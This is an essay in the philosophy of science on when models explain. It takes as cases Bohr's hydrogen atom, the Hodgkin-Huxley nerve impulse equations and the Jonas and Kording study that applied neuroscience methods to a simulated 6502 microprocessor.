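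Bohr's constant has quantitative motivation, because physicists had measured the electron's charge, its ratio of charge to mass and Planck's constant without using the hydrogen lines. Anyone who had those results and accepted Bohr's assumptions could have worked out roughly where the red line lies without seeing it. That is why Bohr's match to within 6% was impressive, even though Balmer's formula fits thousands of times more closely. Balmer's close fit is good evidence for the pattern of the lines, but his constant was bound to be about the right size because he had calculated it from those lines.

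Bohr did not derive e, m or h, just as physicists have not derived G. The value of quantitative motivation also depends on how people obtained the numbers. Physicists now use the Rydberg constant, which they can measure extremely precisely, to help determine the electron's mass, so the modern agreement between the constant's calculated and measured values is a less independent check than Bohr's rough agreement was.

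Bohr had weaker grounds for the pattern of the lines than for the Rydberg constant. He later recalled that everything became clear to him when he saw Balmer's formula, so he knew what pattern his theory had to produce. In the 1913 paper, he first derived the permitted orbits by assuming that an electron captured by a nucleus emits light at half the frequency of its final orbit. He added that somewhat different assumptions would lead to the same orbits.

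The historians John Heilbron and Thomas Kuhn concluded that Rydberg's formula was itself a premise of the model. Wilholt replies that Bohr needed only the formula's form, and another of Bohr's derivations shows why. Suppose we know that the lines follow ν = C(1/b² − 1/a²), but not the value of C. If each line comes from a drop between two states, the energies of the states must be −hC/n². For large n, a drop from state n + 1 to state n then gives light with a frequency close to 2C/n³. Bohr required that, for such large orbits, the light have the same frequency as the electron's orbit, as in the older physics. Ordinary mechanics gives the orbital frequency from the electron's energy, charge and mass, and the two frequencies agree only if C = 2π²me⁴/h³. Bohr therefore needed the spectrum for the form of the formula but not for the value of the constant.

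### Helium, heavy hydrogen and an electric field

The most famous test of the model came from spectral lines that astronomers had assigned to the wrong element. *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, recounts that Williamina Fleming discovered the lines in the light of the star ζ Puppis. Many people attributed them to an unusual form of hydrogen. In 1912 Alfred Fowler produced the same lines in a tube of hydrogen and helium, but not in one with only hydrogen.

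Bohr assigned the lines to helium atoms that have only one electron left. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so the attraction is 2e²/r², and the e⁴ in the formula becomes 4e⁴:

ν = 4C(1/b² − 1/a²)

For b = 4 and a = 6, this gives 4C(1/16 − 1/36), which equals C(1/4 − 1/9), the frequency of hydrogen's red line. For a = 5 or a = 7, the frequency matches no hydrogen line. Every second line in this helium series should therefore fall on one of Balmer's lines, which explains why people thought the series came from hydrogen.

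Fowler objected that the match was not quite exact. According to Bohr's formula, the constant for helium should be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was about 4.0016. In a reply in *Nature*, *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913), Bohr corrected a simplification. His first paper had assumed that the electron's mass is negligible beside that of the nucleus, so that the nucleus stays still. In fact both bodies circle their common centre of mass. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass m with

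mM/(m + M) = m/(1 + m/M)

where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times as heavy, so the predicted ratio becomes

4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163

In the 1915 paper, Bohr gave the factor by which the ratio exceeds 4 as 1.000409 in theory and 1.000408 from Fowler's measurements.

Bohr knew what ratio he had to reach when he made this correction, but he could not adjust the correction to fit, because the masses were already known. He had also stated the simplification before Fowler objected to the result. The test needed Fowler's precise measurements. AIP calculates that the wavelengths published in 1897 would have given a ratio of 4.00011 or 4.00101, depending on which of two sets one used.

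Other experiments supported the assignment to helium. Evan Evans obtained the lines from helium so pure that no hydrogen lines appeared. Rau found that about 13 volts were enough to produce Balmer's lines, whereas the disputed lines needed about 80. Bohr's theory gave 13.6 volts for removing hydrogen's electron and 81.3 for removing both of helium's.

The correction for nuclear mass also implied that a heavier form of hydrogen would have slightly different lines. *The isotope effect* (Kragh, 2011) describes how Bohr considered a hydrogen nucleus of three times the usual mass and, with a colleague in Copenhagen, looked for its lines without success. For a nucleus of twice the usual mass, the theory shifts the red line by about 0.18 nanometres. In 1932 this kind of shift led to the discovery of this isotope, deuterium. Deuterium has the same nuclear charge as ordinary hydrogen, so comparing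 the two comes close to an intervention on the mass alone, whereas comparing hydrogen with helium changes charge and mass together.

Johannes Stark had found that when an experimenter switches on a strong electric field, each hydrogen line splits into several, with gaps that grow in proportion to the field. Balmer's formula has no term for the field, but Bohr made a rough calculation of the distance between the two strong outer components. Stark's measured distances were between 79% and 90% of the calculated ones.

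### A rule for the planets

In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised a formula for the planets' distances from the sun. Taking the earth's distance as 1, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵏ

with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars, and so on. Mercury needs an exception and gets 0.4. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, the rule gave 19.6 for it and the true distance was 19.2. The rule also had a gap at 2.8, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres there. But for Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846, the rule gives 38.8 and the true distance is 30.1.

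Before the discovery of Neptune in 1846, the Titius-Bode rule was in much the same position as Balmer's formula in 1885. Each had a few constants chosen to fit a short list of measurements, and each then fit new measurements as well. Nothing in that record showed that the rule would fail at the next planet while Balmer's formula would keep working. Balmer himself wrote that only observation could decide whether his formula held for lines further into the ultraviolet.

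Newton's laws allow a planet to orbit the sun at any distance, so they provide no reason for the numbers 0.4 and 0.3 in the Titius-Bode rule. A physical reason for those numbers would have helped people judge how far to trust the rule. Bohr's derivation helps people judge Balmer's formula, because it shows what the formula depends on and therefore when to expect it to fail.

### Explaining with orbits that do not exist

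Quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model in the mid-1920s. The new theory gives hydrogen the same energies, apart from small corrections, but its electron does not follow a path around the nucleus. In the lowest state the electron's orbital angular momentum is zero, whereas Bohr's condition makes it h/2π.

Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises of an explanation to be true, so by their standard Bohr's model never explained the spectrum. Wilholt thinks the model did explain the spectrum by the standards of 1913, because it showed why, for all anyone then knew, hydrogen might have to emit exactly these lines. On this view, it is no longer an acceptable explanation.

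Bokulich (2009) makes the stronger claim in *Explanatory Fictions* that some fictions really do explain. Her examples include Bohr's atom and other models in which electrons follow orbits. She argues that these models explain because they capture the pattern of counterfactual dependence in the real system. Bohr's atom does this over a certain range, since it correctly shows how the spectral lines change with the charge and mass of the nucleus and, roughly, with an electric field. Bokulich adopts Woodward's idea of what-if questions but drops his requirement of an intervention, because a fictional orbit cannot cause anything.

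This account needs some way to exclude bad fictions. Ptolemy's astronomy moved the planets on epicycles, small circles whose centres travel around larger circles, and astronomers could use it to calculate a planet's position on any date. To exclude epicycles, Bokulich (2012), in *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions*, relies on the demand that something must justify the use of the model. King (2014), in *Idealization and Structural Explanation in Physics*, sets out what this involves:

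- Current science must regard the fiction as relevant to what it is supposed to explain.
- Someone must be able to specify where the model represents the world adequately.
- There must be a way to translate results about the fiction into conclusions about the real system.

Bohr's atom gets its justification from modern semiclassical mechanics, which uses classical orbits to approximate quantum results. Epicycles have nothing comparable.

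Other philosophers deny that false models explain. Michael Strevens divides an idealised model into a true part, which explains by identifying the factors that make a difference, and a false part, which only indicates the factors that don't. Carl Craver identifies explanations with the causes and mechanisms themselves, so an orbit that doesn't exist cannot be an explanation. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, replies to Craver that explanations can be good or bad, while a rock or a flow of ions simply exists. In response to Strevens, she doubts that a model's true and false parts can always be separated.

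The parts of Bohr's atom that explain the spectrum are hard to separate from the parts that don't. The charge, the mass, Planck's constant, the electrical force and the energy levels all survive in quantum mechanics, so Strevens could say that they explain the lines and the orbits do not. But Bohr uses the orbits to derive the energy levels from the force. Without them, the model is only a list of energies with no derivation, much like Rydberg's formula. It seems fair to say that the energy levels explain the lines, and that Bohr's account of the levels correctly identifies what they depend on but is wrong about why.

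In *On structural accounts of model-explanations*, King objects that what-if questions cannot separate good fictions from bad ones. Nobody can count how many such questions a model answers, because any continuous quantity yields infinitely many, so one can only compare models of the same phenomena. Copernicus's astronomy answers more than Ptolemy's because it also accounts for the phases of Venus. But full quantum mechanics likewise answers more than semiclassical models, so if this comparison rules out epicycles, it also rules out the models Bokulich wants to defend. If epicycles are instead ruled out because they lack justification, then scientists' current views decide the matter and the pattern of dependence contributes little. King takes this as a problem for any account that relies on a structural match between model and world.

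The objection is strong against Bokulich's further claim that semiclassical models sometimes explain better than quantum mechanics does, but weaker against Bohr's atom, which can be explanatory without meeting that standard. Quantum mechanics explains more deeply because it also accounts for how bright the lines are, but Bohr's model can still explain, just as Galileo's law of falling bodies still did after Newton's theory explained more.

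In *Explanatory fictions*, Schindler (2013) calls Bokulich's account unworkable as it stands. Bokulich says that fictions explain independently, but also that they explain only if they have a justification. If Bohr's orbits get their justification from quantum mechanics, it is hard to see what they explain on their own. Schindler also questions Bokulich's decision to give up interventions. In Bohr's model, as in the flagpole example, the dependence runs both ways, since different energy levels would mean different lines and different lines would mean different energy levels. Without interventions, Bokulich needs some other reason to say that the levels explain the lines and not the reverse.

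Another difficulty is how closely the model has to match the world. Bokulich has described the required match as an isomorphism, meaning that the patterns of dependence in the model and in the world correspond part by part. But we can ask how the lines would change if the orbits in Bohr's atom were ellipses, and that question has no counterpart in real hydrogen, which has no orbits. A looser requirement is that people can work out what would happen in the model and know which results apply to real atoms. They would apply the effect of a heavier nucleus and ignore the path of the electron. Physicists use the model this way today, but in 1913 they did not yet know which results to ignore.

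### Hard to vary, and gears

The physicist David Deutsch argues that good explanations are *hard to vary*, meaning that one cannot change their details and still account for the same facts. His example of a bad explanation is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could easily have changed the story to fit. The explanation based on the tilt of the earth's axis cannot be adjusted in this way, because the tilt makes the seasons opposite in the two hemispheres.

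Balmer's formula is hard to vary only in that its constant has to fit the measured wavelengths. Changing the constant by even a tenth of a percent would spoil the match with Ångström's measurements. When the wavelengths from Vogel and Huggins turned out slightly shorter than the formula's, Balmer also tried 364.5 as the constant, and nothing else had to change. If every hydrogen line had had twice its actual wavelength, he could have doubled the constant. Bohr could not have done that, because he calculated his constant from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, and changing any of these to fit would have contradicted other experiments. His reasons for the permitted orbits were easier to vary, as his alternative derivations show. Although his constant was hard to vary, he derived it using orbits that electrons do not actually follow.

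Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, say that a model has *gears* if its parts constrain one another. One test is whether someone who forgot a value in the model could work it out again from the rest. Bohr's C passes because it can be calculated from e, m and h, but recovering Balmer's 364.56 would require going back to the measured lines. For these constants, the test amounts to asking whether the number has quantitative motivation.

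The test does not show the direction of explanation, though. Someone who forgot Planck's constant could calculate it from the hydrogen lines and the electron's charge and mass, but the lines don't explain why the constant has that value, any more than a shadow explains a flagpole's height.

John Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* proposes a different test. A model has gears if it makes predictions about the inside of a system that could turn out false even when all its predictions about outward behaviour are correct. Wentworth's example is a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. With enough data, a statistical model could predict the wheel's rotation very accurately, but its user still wouldn't know whether the box contained three gears or five.

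Bohr's model passes this test and Balmer's formula fails it, because only the model describes the inside of an atom. The model implies that hydrogen's electron normally circles in an orbit about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres across, and that the diameter of the nth orbit is proportional to n². Bohr used this to explain why observers had seen 33 of Balmer's lines in some stars but only 12 in laboratory tubes. An orbit with n = 33 would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ centimetres across, and atoms that large have room only in extremely thin gas.

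A model can pass Wentworth's test and still be wrong about the internals, as Bohr's was about the orbits. Wentworth argues for gears mainly because they help people predict what a system will do when conditions change or someone alters its parts. Bohr's model predicted the spectrum well when the nucleus had twice the charge or twice the mass. It failed when the atom had a second electron, and Bohr and his colleagues never derived the spectrum of ordinary helium from it.

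## The nerve impulse: equations that came before the ion channel was known

Bohr derived the hydrogen lines from a specific picture of the atom that was partly wrong. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse and told readers not to treat the equations' success as support for the accompanying physical picture. The equations predict impulses well and helped earn both men a Nobel Prize in 1963, but philosophers still disagree about whether the equations explain the impulse.

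### From the voltage clamp to the equations

A nerve cell sends signals along its axon, a long thin fibre. At rest, the inside of the axon is about 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. In an *action potential*, or nerve impulse, the voltage rises quickly to about +35 mV, drops a little below its resting value and then recovers. Sodium ions, which are more concentrated outside, flow in and raise the voltage, then potassium ions, which are more concentrated inside, flow out and lower it.

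Each kind of ion has an *equilibrium voltage* at which it has no net tendency to cross the membrane. The current it carries depends on how far the membrane voltage is from this equilibrium and on the membrane's *conductance* to that ion, meaning how easily the ion gets through. In a freely firing axon, voltage changes conductance, conductance changes current and current changes voltage, so it is hard to find out what depends on what.

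The *voltage clamp* breaks this loop. An electronic circuit moves the voltage to a chosen level and supplies whatever current will hold it there. This comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the experimenter sets the voltage and the ions no longer affect it. Hodgkin and Huxley used the squid's giant axon, which at about half a millimetre across is thick enough for an electrode to run along the inside. When they made the inside less negative (*depolarised* the membrane), its sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell again, although the voltage stayed the same. Its potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed high. They also lowered the sodium concentration outside until the sodium current ran outwards. This outward current followed the same time course as before, which suggested that the conductance depends on the voltage and not on the current.

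Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, treat the membrane as a circuit with four parallel paths. The total current I through each square centimetre is

I = C dV/dt + ḡ_K n⁴(V − V_K) + ḡ_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + ḡ_L(V − V_L)

Here V is the voltage measured from its resting value, with depolarisation counted as positive, as in modern textbooks. The four terms are:

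- The *capacitive current*, C dV/dt, is the charge that builds up on the two faces of the membrane as the voltage changes. Under the clamp it is zero.
- The *potassium current* is the maximum potassium conductance ḡ_K, times the fraction n⁴ of it that is available, times the distance from potassium's equilibrium voltage V_K.
- The *sodium current* has the same form, with m³h as the available fraction.
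- The *leak current* is a small flow of chloride and other ions, with a constant conductance.

The variables n, m and h, which later writers call *gating variables*, lie between 0 and 1. Each follows an equation like the one for n:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

One can think of n as the proportion of some particles that are in the right position to let potassium through. Particles move into position at the rate α and out of it at the rate β, and both rates depend on the voltage. For n, at 6.3°C and in units of one per millisecond, the rates are

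α = 0.01(10 − V)/(exp[(10 − V)/10] − 1)

β = 0.125 exp(−V/80)

At rest, V is 0, α is 0.058 and β is 0.125. The two movements balance when n = α/(α + β) = 0.32, so n⁴ is about 0.01 and only 1% of the maximum potassium conductance is available. If the clamp depolarises the membrane by 25 mV, n rises towards 0.68 and n⁴ towards 0.21. After one millisecond, n has risen a quarter of the way, but n⁴ less than a tenth. The fourth power therefore produces the slow start seen in the records. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, a history of the field, explains that several particles must all move before ions can pass, but a single one moving back is enough to stop them.

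The other two variables, m and h, produce the rise and fall of the sodium conductance. After the same 25 mV step, m rises from 0.05 to 0.50, mostly within half a millisecond. Meanwhile h falls from 0.60 to 0.05, but most of that fall takes about 2.5 milliseconds, and most of the change in n takes about 3.5. Sodium therefore starts to flow first, then the fall in h shuts it off while potassium flow increases. Without the clamp, the incoming sodium depolarises the membrane further, which raises m further, and the voltage rises rapidly until the changes in h and n bring it down.

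### Measured numbers and fitted curves

Hodgkin and Huxley measured the membrane's capacity (about 1 microfarad per square centimetre) and the equilibrium voltages of sodium and potassium, but they had to extrapolate the maximum conductances. In one axon the potassium conductance reached 20 millisiemens per square centimetre at a depolarisation of 100 mV and seemed to be levelling off, so they put the maximum near 24. The leak conductance varied a lot between axons, and they did not know it well.

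Hodgkin and Huxley obtained the rates α and β by fitting a curve to each clamp record and calculating the rates from the time constant that fitted best. They then plotted the rates from several axons against voltage and looked for simple formulas that fitted the points. Their formula for α resembles one that the biophysicist D. E. Goldman had derived for a charged particle in an electric field. They acknowledged that the analogy is limited, because the two rates would be symmetrical in Goldman's theory and theirs are not. They also chose the fourth power as a simple fit to the data. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the initial delay better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the complication.

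### What the equations predicted

A clamped axon cannot fire, because the circuit holds its voltage constant. To predict an impulse, Hodgkin and Huxley let the voltage V change with the currents and calculated the result step by step. They did not adjust any constant to make the result fit. They added that such adjustments would have been very difficult anyway, because in most cases nobody could tell in advance how changing one equation would affect the solution.

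When an impulse travels along an axon, its speed enters the equation as an unknown. Hodgkin and Huxley guessed a value and calculated the voltage from it. A wrong guess sent the voltage off towards plus or minus infinity, while the right one brought it back to rest. This gave them a constant K of 10.47 per millisecond, and the speed follows from

speed = √(Ka/2RC)

where a is the axon's radius, R the electrical resistivity of its contents and C the membrane's capacity. In one axon, they measured a as 0.0238 centimetres, R as 35.4 ohm-centimetres and C as 1 microfarad per square centimetre, which gives 18.8 metres per second. The impulse actually travelled at 21.2 metres per second, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

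Other predictions were about as accurate. The calculated threshold for firing was about 6 mV of depolarisation, against about 8 mV in the experiment. The membrane's calculated total conductance peaked at between 31 and 53 millisiemens per square centimetre, depending on the conditions, and Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis had measured an average peak of 40 in 1939. The equations also reproduce the refractory period, the short time after an impulse when the axon will not fire again or fires only weakly.

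The equations also account for an odd effect. If a current makes the inside of the axon more negative than usual and then stops, the axon fires, although no current has depolarised it. In the equations, the extra negativity lowers n and raises h. When the voltage returns to its resting value, less potassium than usual flows out and more sodium flows in, which is enough to start an impulse.

The calculated impulses also had errors, most of which Hodgkin and Huxley could trace. The peaks were too sharp, and the exchange of sodium between the inside and outside of the axon was too small. Both errors fit with a potassium conductance that rises too early, which happens because the equations use only a fourth power. The exchange of potassium was too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for this.

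Hodgkin and Huxley chose these numbers to fit the clamp records, which came from experiments in which no impulse occurred. The numbers therefore have quantitative motivation as part of a prediction of the impulse, but not as a description of those records. Balmer's constant, by contrast, came from some of the lines that his formula describes. Even so, the rates α and β are less well grounded than Bohr's constant. Bohr could look up the charge of the electron, while Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating the course of the conductances from first principles.

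At the end of their paper, Hodgkin and Huxley write that the agreement with experiment is no evidence that the equations are "anything more than an empirical description" of how the conductances change over time. Equations of a very different form would probably have done equally well, so the agreement does not support the idea of moving particles. In the next paragraph, however, they say that fairly simple changes in permeability, in response to changes in voltage, are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had calculated.

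These statements are compatible if they concern different questions. Hodgkin and Huxley claimed to know why an axon fires as it does, given how its conductances respond to voltage, but not why the conductances respond that way.

### What the channels turned out to be

Sodium and potassium cross the membrane through *ion channels*, which are proteins with a pore that can open and close. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a historical review, Hodgkin and Huxley never mention channels in their 1952 papers. Bertil Hille, who did much to establish that channels exist, recalled that at Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanism. In 1976, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann used a new technique, the patch clamp, to confirm that channels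 exist, according to another review, *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*. In 1998, Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel.

Some of Hodgkin and Huxley's guesses from 1952 were right. They suggested that potassium crosses the membrane only where four similar particles are in position, and Levy notes in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that four subunits do change shape when a potassium channel opens. However, the channel twists open, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley pictured the particles travelling from one side of the membrane to the other. The match on four was also partly luck, because they thought a fifth or sixth power might fit better and chose the fourth for simplicity.

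Hodgkin and Huxley were also partly right about *inactivation*, the process, represented by h, by which the sodium conductance falls again. They had considered writing the sodium conductance with either one variable that follows a more complicated equation or two simpler variables, m and h. They could not decide between these from their records, so they chose two variables because it was easier. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas used an enzyme inside the axon to remove inactivation while sodium could still flow, which supports treating inactivation as a separate process. But their results also indicated that inactivation does not depend on voltage in the way the equation for h implies.

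### Do the equations explain?

In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver argues that the equations alone do not explain the action potential. He ranks descriptions of mechanisms by completeness, from phenomenal models at one end to an ideally complete description at the other, which includes every relevant part, activity and feature of organisation. A *mechanism sketch* includes some of these but leaves gaps. Words such as "activate" or "encode" can hide the gaps if people forget that the words stand for an unknown process.

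Craver also distinguishes models by how well they match the real mechanism. A *how-possibly* model describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, without good evidence that these parts exist. For example, someone could write a program that simulates some of what the visual system does without supposing that the brain runs anything like it. A *how-actually* model describes the parts that do produce the phenomenon. *How-plausibly* models lie in between and fit what people know about the parts so far.

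Craver regards the equations for n, m and h as a phenomenal model of how the conductances change, and the moving particles as a how-possibly model. He relies on Hodgkin and Huxley's own warning and adds that equations, like the one for the flagpole's shadow, do not indicate which variables are causes. He accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley had a partial explanation, a sketch, because they knew that changes in permeability let ions flow and that this flow is a current. But he concludes that scientists could only model the action potential, not explain it, until they discovered the molecular mechanisms.

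Marcel Weber gives physical laws a larger role. In 2005, Weber argued that the model explains in roughly Hempel's way, because the impulse follows from Ohm's law, which gives a current from a conductance and a voltage, together with other physics and facts about the axon. Weber later moved closer to a causal view, on which the model's generalisations explain because they are invariant under interventions and because each part of the system can be changed separately. On this view, it does not matter that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted some of the equations to data or that the particles they proposed were partly wrong.

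The version based on laws has a problem, because Ohm's law gives the current only if the conductance is already known. The timing of the impulse comes largely from how the conductances change, and no law of physics in the model determines those changes. Weber grants that this part of the model was curve fitting, but thinks the rest provides the explanation. Without the equations for n, m and h, however, the rest of the model no longer implies that the axon fires.

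Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, defends the fitted part too. Pence distinguishes fitting a stock curve, such as a straight line, to data from estimating the numbers in a causal model one already has in mind. Hodgkin and Huxley had experimental reasons to think that conductance depends on voltage, and they used the curves to find out how much. Pence thinks they were warning that the evidence of the time could not decide between two kinds of model, not that their model makes no causal claims. Craver compares the equations to Ptolemy's epicycles, which Craver thinks carry no commitment to anything real. Pence replies that later experimenters found the equation for h to be wrong about inactivation, which would be impossible if the equation made no claims about the axon.

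The clamp experiments do seem to settle the direction of causation, though, because the experimenters set the voltage and the conductance followed. The equations alone do not show that direction, but people who know it can still use them to explain, as they can with the flagpole.

### The whole cell as a sum of small events

Levy accepts that the model does not explain how channels open, but denies that this makes it a sketch, which has gaps that scientists would like to fill. Levy considers it an *abstraction*, which leaves out details because a particular question does not need them. In Levy's view, the model explains how the many small molecular events in an axon together produce the electrical behaviour of the whole axon.

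For this purpose, it is enough to assume that the membrane contains many separate gates, each either open or closed, and that each is open with a probability that depends on the voltage but not on the other gates. The membrane's conductance is then the sum of the conductances of the open gates. Suppose each gate is open with a probability of 20%. Out of 100 gates, typically between 16 and 24 are open at any moment, so the current is noisy. Out of a million, the number typically stays within about 400 of 200,000, a variation of 0.2%. Random gates can therefore produce a smooth current, and n⁴ and m³h give the proportion of gates that are open.

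Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had ruled out an earlier idea of their own, in which negatively charged carrier molecules ferry sodium across, because it predicted a large outward current before the inward one and they saw none. They also found that warming the axon makes the sodium conductance rise much faster but has little effect on its maximum, as expected if heat speeds up the gates without adding more. Better evidence came in 1980, when Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher recorded currents through single sodium channels. Each current switched on and off in random steps, and the sum of several hundred records looked like the smooth current of a whole cell. As Levy points out, this did not require knowing the structure of a channel.

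The word "deliberately" is the weaker part of Levy's case. Hodgkin later recalled that he and Huxley had hoped to find the molecular mechanism, but settled for the "more pedestrian aim" of finding simple equations when they realised electrical data would not reveal it. Levy acknowledges this, and also that they never explicitly described separate gates. The equations would work just as well if conductance varied smoothly everywhere in the membrane. But people can use a model to answer a question its makers did not mainly have in mind, and neuroscientists have since built many models of the same form. In 1971, for example, John Connor and Charles Stevens added another potassium current to describe neurons in gastropods, the group that includes snails.

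Whether leaving out detail can improve an explanation is a more general question, which physicists face in a sharper form with fluids and magnets.

### Mechanisms and what-if questions

*Explanation in Neurobiology* (Woodward, 2014) applies the interventionist account to neuroscience. In the version published in 2017, Woodward writes that a model which meets the interventionist requirements explains "even if it fails to be mechanistic". The Hodgkin-Huxley equations do well by this standard because they can be used to calculate what would happen if the axon were thicker, if there were less sodium outside it, or if a second shock came two milliseconds after the first.

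Craver defends mechanisms partly on Woodward's terms, so this is a less direct conflict than it may look. We can answer some what-if questions with a phenomenal model and more with a description of the mechanism, because the description shows why the relationships in the model hold and therefore when they will fail. Craver illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees, which had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick without dropping it into a trap. Three of seven learned to push from the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following the same rule, which suggests they had not learned why it worked.

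Tetrodotoxin is a poison that stops axons from firing. Setting the maximum sodium conductance to zero in the equations represents its effect, but nothing in the equations indicates that the poison has this effect or that it would leave the potassium current alone. Someone who knows that tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels can predict both.

This defence supports a weaker conclusion than the one Craver draws. If mechanisms matter because they let us answer more what-if questions, then explanation comes in degrees, and the number of questions sets no threshold at which a model begins to explain. We can already answer a great many with the 1952 model. It would explain less deeply than a model that includes the channels, because it treats the numbers in α and β as fixed, like the 4.9 in Galileo's law.

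Siegel and Craver (2023) argue in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the two approaches need not be rivals. They distinguish *etiological* explanations, which cite earlier causes, from *constitutive* ones, which describe how the parts of a system produce its behaviour. When a hair dryer heats a balloon until it pops, the ideal gas law helps explain the pop because it shows how volume depends on temperature. But the law only restates more precisely the fact that gases expand when heated, and explaining that fact requires an account of the molecules. They say that mechanists, including Craver, accept Woodward's account of causes and add an account of parts.

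Applied to the axon, this distinction resolves much of the dispute:

- **Why did this axon fire just now?** A shock depolarised it by 15 mV, and its threshold was about 6 mV. The equations show how the firing depended on the shock, so both sides can accept this as an etiological explanation.
- **Why does the voltage rise steeply and then fall below its resting value?** Sodium rushes in, then inactivation stops it while potassium flows out. This is a constitutive explanation at the level of currents, and the currents are real.
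- **Why does sodium conductance rise when the membrane is depolarised?** The equations for m and h describe this rise and do not explain it. An answer requires the channels.

Craver's criticism is right about the conductances but too strong when applied to the whole action potential. Hodgkin and Huxley made about the same distinction in 1952.

Siegel and Craver also argue that interventionism cannot handle constitutive explanation without additions. In one of their examples, removing a brain region stops people from recalling memories. The region may still have no role in memory, because the operation could have caused swelling next to it that disrupted recall. This example seems weaker than they suggest, since Woodward's definition already excludes interventions that affect the result by another route. Their argument about parts and wholes is better. The flow of sodium is part of the action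 potential, whereas a shock comes before the action potential and causes it. Woodward's definition assumes that the factor and the result are separate, so it needs revision to apply here. Philosophers have proposed several revisions but have not agreed on one.

According to Siegel and Craver, the mechanists Peter Machamer and James Bogen think that counterfactuals leave out how an input becomes an output, and would not accept the proposed alliance. It is also unsettled how much detail a constitutive explanation must include. Pence points out that biologists say a sodium channel undergoes a "conformational change" without knowing all the details, much as Hodgkin and Huxley spoke of inactivation. If explaining the action potential required every molecular detail, nobody would have explained it yet.

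## A microprocessor and a mapped nervous system: what access to every part shows

Hodgkin and Huxley could not see what let the ions through the membrane, but researchers who study the MOS 6502, a computer chip from the 1970s, can examine every part of it. The 6502 ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor at every moment, and it is accurate enough to start the original video games.

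In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied this simulated chip as if it were an animal, with the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its three "behaviours". Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal it.

### Neuroscience on a chip

They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed to sort neurons into types by their connections. They applied it to the part of the chip that contains three *registers*, small stores that hold one number each. The algorithm identified the transistors that hold a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, those that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and a group that controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups reflect real differences in wiring,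 although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. But they don't show how the chip runs a program.

Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, so some transistors seemed to be specific to Donkey Kong and others to Space Invaders.

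In vision research, a *tuning curve* shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with a feature of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors showed strong tuning. Jonas and Kording present five examples and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

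They also used *dimensionality reduction*, which approximates many signals as mixtures of a few. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components, a number chosen by hand as the easiest to interpret, and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The method found signals that matter, but someone who knows that a chip has a clock still doesn't know what it does at each tick.

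Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the registers. In Pitfall, though, it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, also affects the registers.

### True counterfactuals about the wrong parts

The removals meet Woodward's definition of an intervention better than almost any surgery could, because forcing one transistor on in a simulation affects the game only through that transistor. So if any one of the single-game transistors for Donkey Kong had been stuck on, Donkey Kong would not have started and the other two games would have. Jonas and Kording still call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that these are Donkey Kong transistors, because transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that any program may use.

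An invented fault shows how this can happen. The chip adds binary numbers column by column and carries, as people do on paper. Suppose a fault blocks the carry from the fourth column to the fifth. The sum 5 + 3 still comes out right, because 0101 + 0011 = 1000 doesn't use that carry. But 9 + 8 is 1001 + 1000 = 10001, and without the carry the chip gets 0001, which is 1 instead of 17. The fault could therefore stop Donkey Kong alone if no other game uses a sum like this while it starts.

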